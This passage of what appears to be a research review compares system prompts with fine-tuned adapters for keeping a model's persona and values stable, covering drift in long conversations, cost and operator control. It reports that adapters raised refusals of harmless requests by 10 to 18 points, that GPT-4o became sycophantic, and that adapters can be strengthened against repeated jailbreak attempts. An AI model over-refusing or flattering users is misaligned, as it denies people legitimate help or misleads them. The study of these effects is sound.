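The comparison favours training because the adapter learned from 45 million tokens of worked examples, while the prompt was a summary. A longer prompt with examples, or a reminder placed after the filler, might have held up better. All four models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and the effects were smaller and more variable in three of them than in the fourth.

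The adapters also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points, somewhat more than the prompts did, and reduced performance on coding and tool use. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed little.

### Drift over long conversations

A persona can also fade without an attacker or filler. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of conversation with a copy of itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises one proposed explanation, that the system prompt has less influence as the rest of the conversation grows.

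Trained characters drift as well. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) followed chat models through conversations of up to 15 turns with no system prompt, so any character they showed came from training. During coding and writing tasks, the models' internal activations stayed in the usual range for an assistant, but they moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

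How well a trained persona lasts depends on the training method. *OSPD* (2026) measured persona consistency after 10 and 60 turns:

| Training method | 10 turns | 60 turns |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| Reinforcement learning over several turns | 86.0 | 74.0 |
| Self-distillation on the model's own long conversations | 88.2 | 83.0 |

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning kept personas more consistent than SFT over 10 to 60 utterances. Practice on long conversations probably helps because the model learns to recover from its own small lapses, which it can't practice in SFT on ideal answers. In the main *OSPD* comparison, every method also had a short persona description in the prompt, so those results compare training methods with each other, not with prompting.

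*Point of Order* (2025) compares prompting with fine-tuning, using simulated speakers in civic meetings. It measures how much the speakers' recognisability changes between early and late turns. The average change was 0.128 with prompts alone and 0.080 after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning gave the smaller change in 12 of 18 matched comparisons. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, fine-tuning would do at least this well about 12% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

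### Cost, revision and control

The model has to process a system prompt with every request. A 1,000-token prompt adds 45 million tokens over 45,000 requests, as much text as Lowet and Kurzeja's constitution corpus. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as processing it in a prompt, so one pass of training would take about as much computation as using the prompt 135,000 times. Training a control adapter doubles that. The estimate leaves out the computation Claude Opus 5 used to write the texts, which was probably larger. It also leaves out the savings from storing the computation for a fixed prompt. Storage saves less for a prompt that changes with the user and the question, like Poole and Jahanbakhsh's.

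Prompts are much quicker to revise than fine-tuned models. A developer can edit a prompt and use it in the next conversation, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o became sycophantic. But the edit may not have the intended effect. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found contradictory claims about how reliably such instructions work. Several of the papers describe writing the instructions as trial and error.

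Fine-tuning a model on one value can also change its adherence to others in unexpected ways. Liu and colleagues measured these side effects in base models trained on one value at a time. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted the side effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's internal activations when it applied the values gave a correlation of 0.45. A developer therefore can't rely on the descriptions alone to predict how training on one value will affect the others. The study did not test whether a prompt has fewer side effects.

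A prompt may be the only option for people who use a commercial model through its provider's service. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested only prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite because the other methods require access to the model's internals. Shen and colleagues trained only open models because commercial providers' policies forbid training on potentially harmful data.

Several parties may write instructions for the same model. Neumann and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which the provider's rules come first, then those of the company that builds the application, then the user's preferences. Each party may be unable to see the others' instructions, and most providers keep their system prompts confidential. An adapter gives control to whoever runs the model. That operator can also increase the adapter's strength when a user repeatedly attempts a jailbreak, for example, though the model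 then also refuses more harmless requests.
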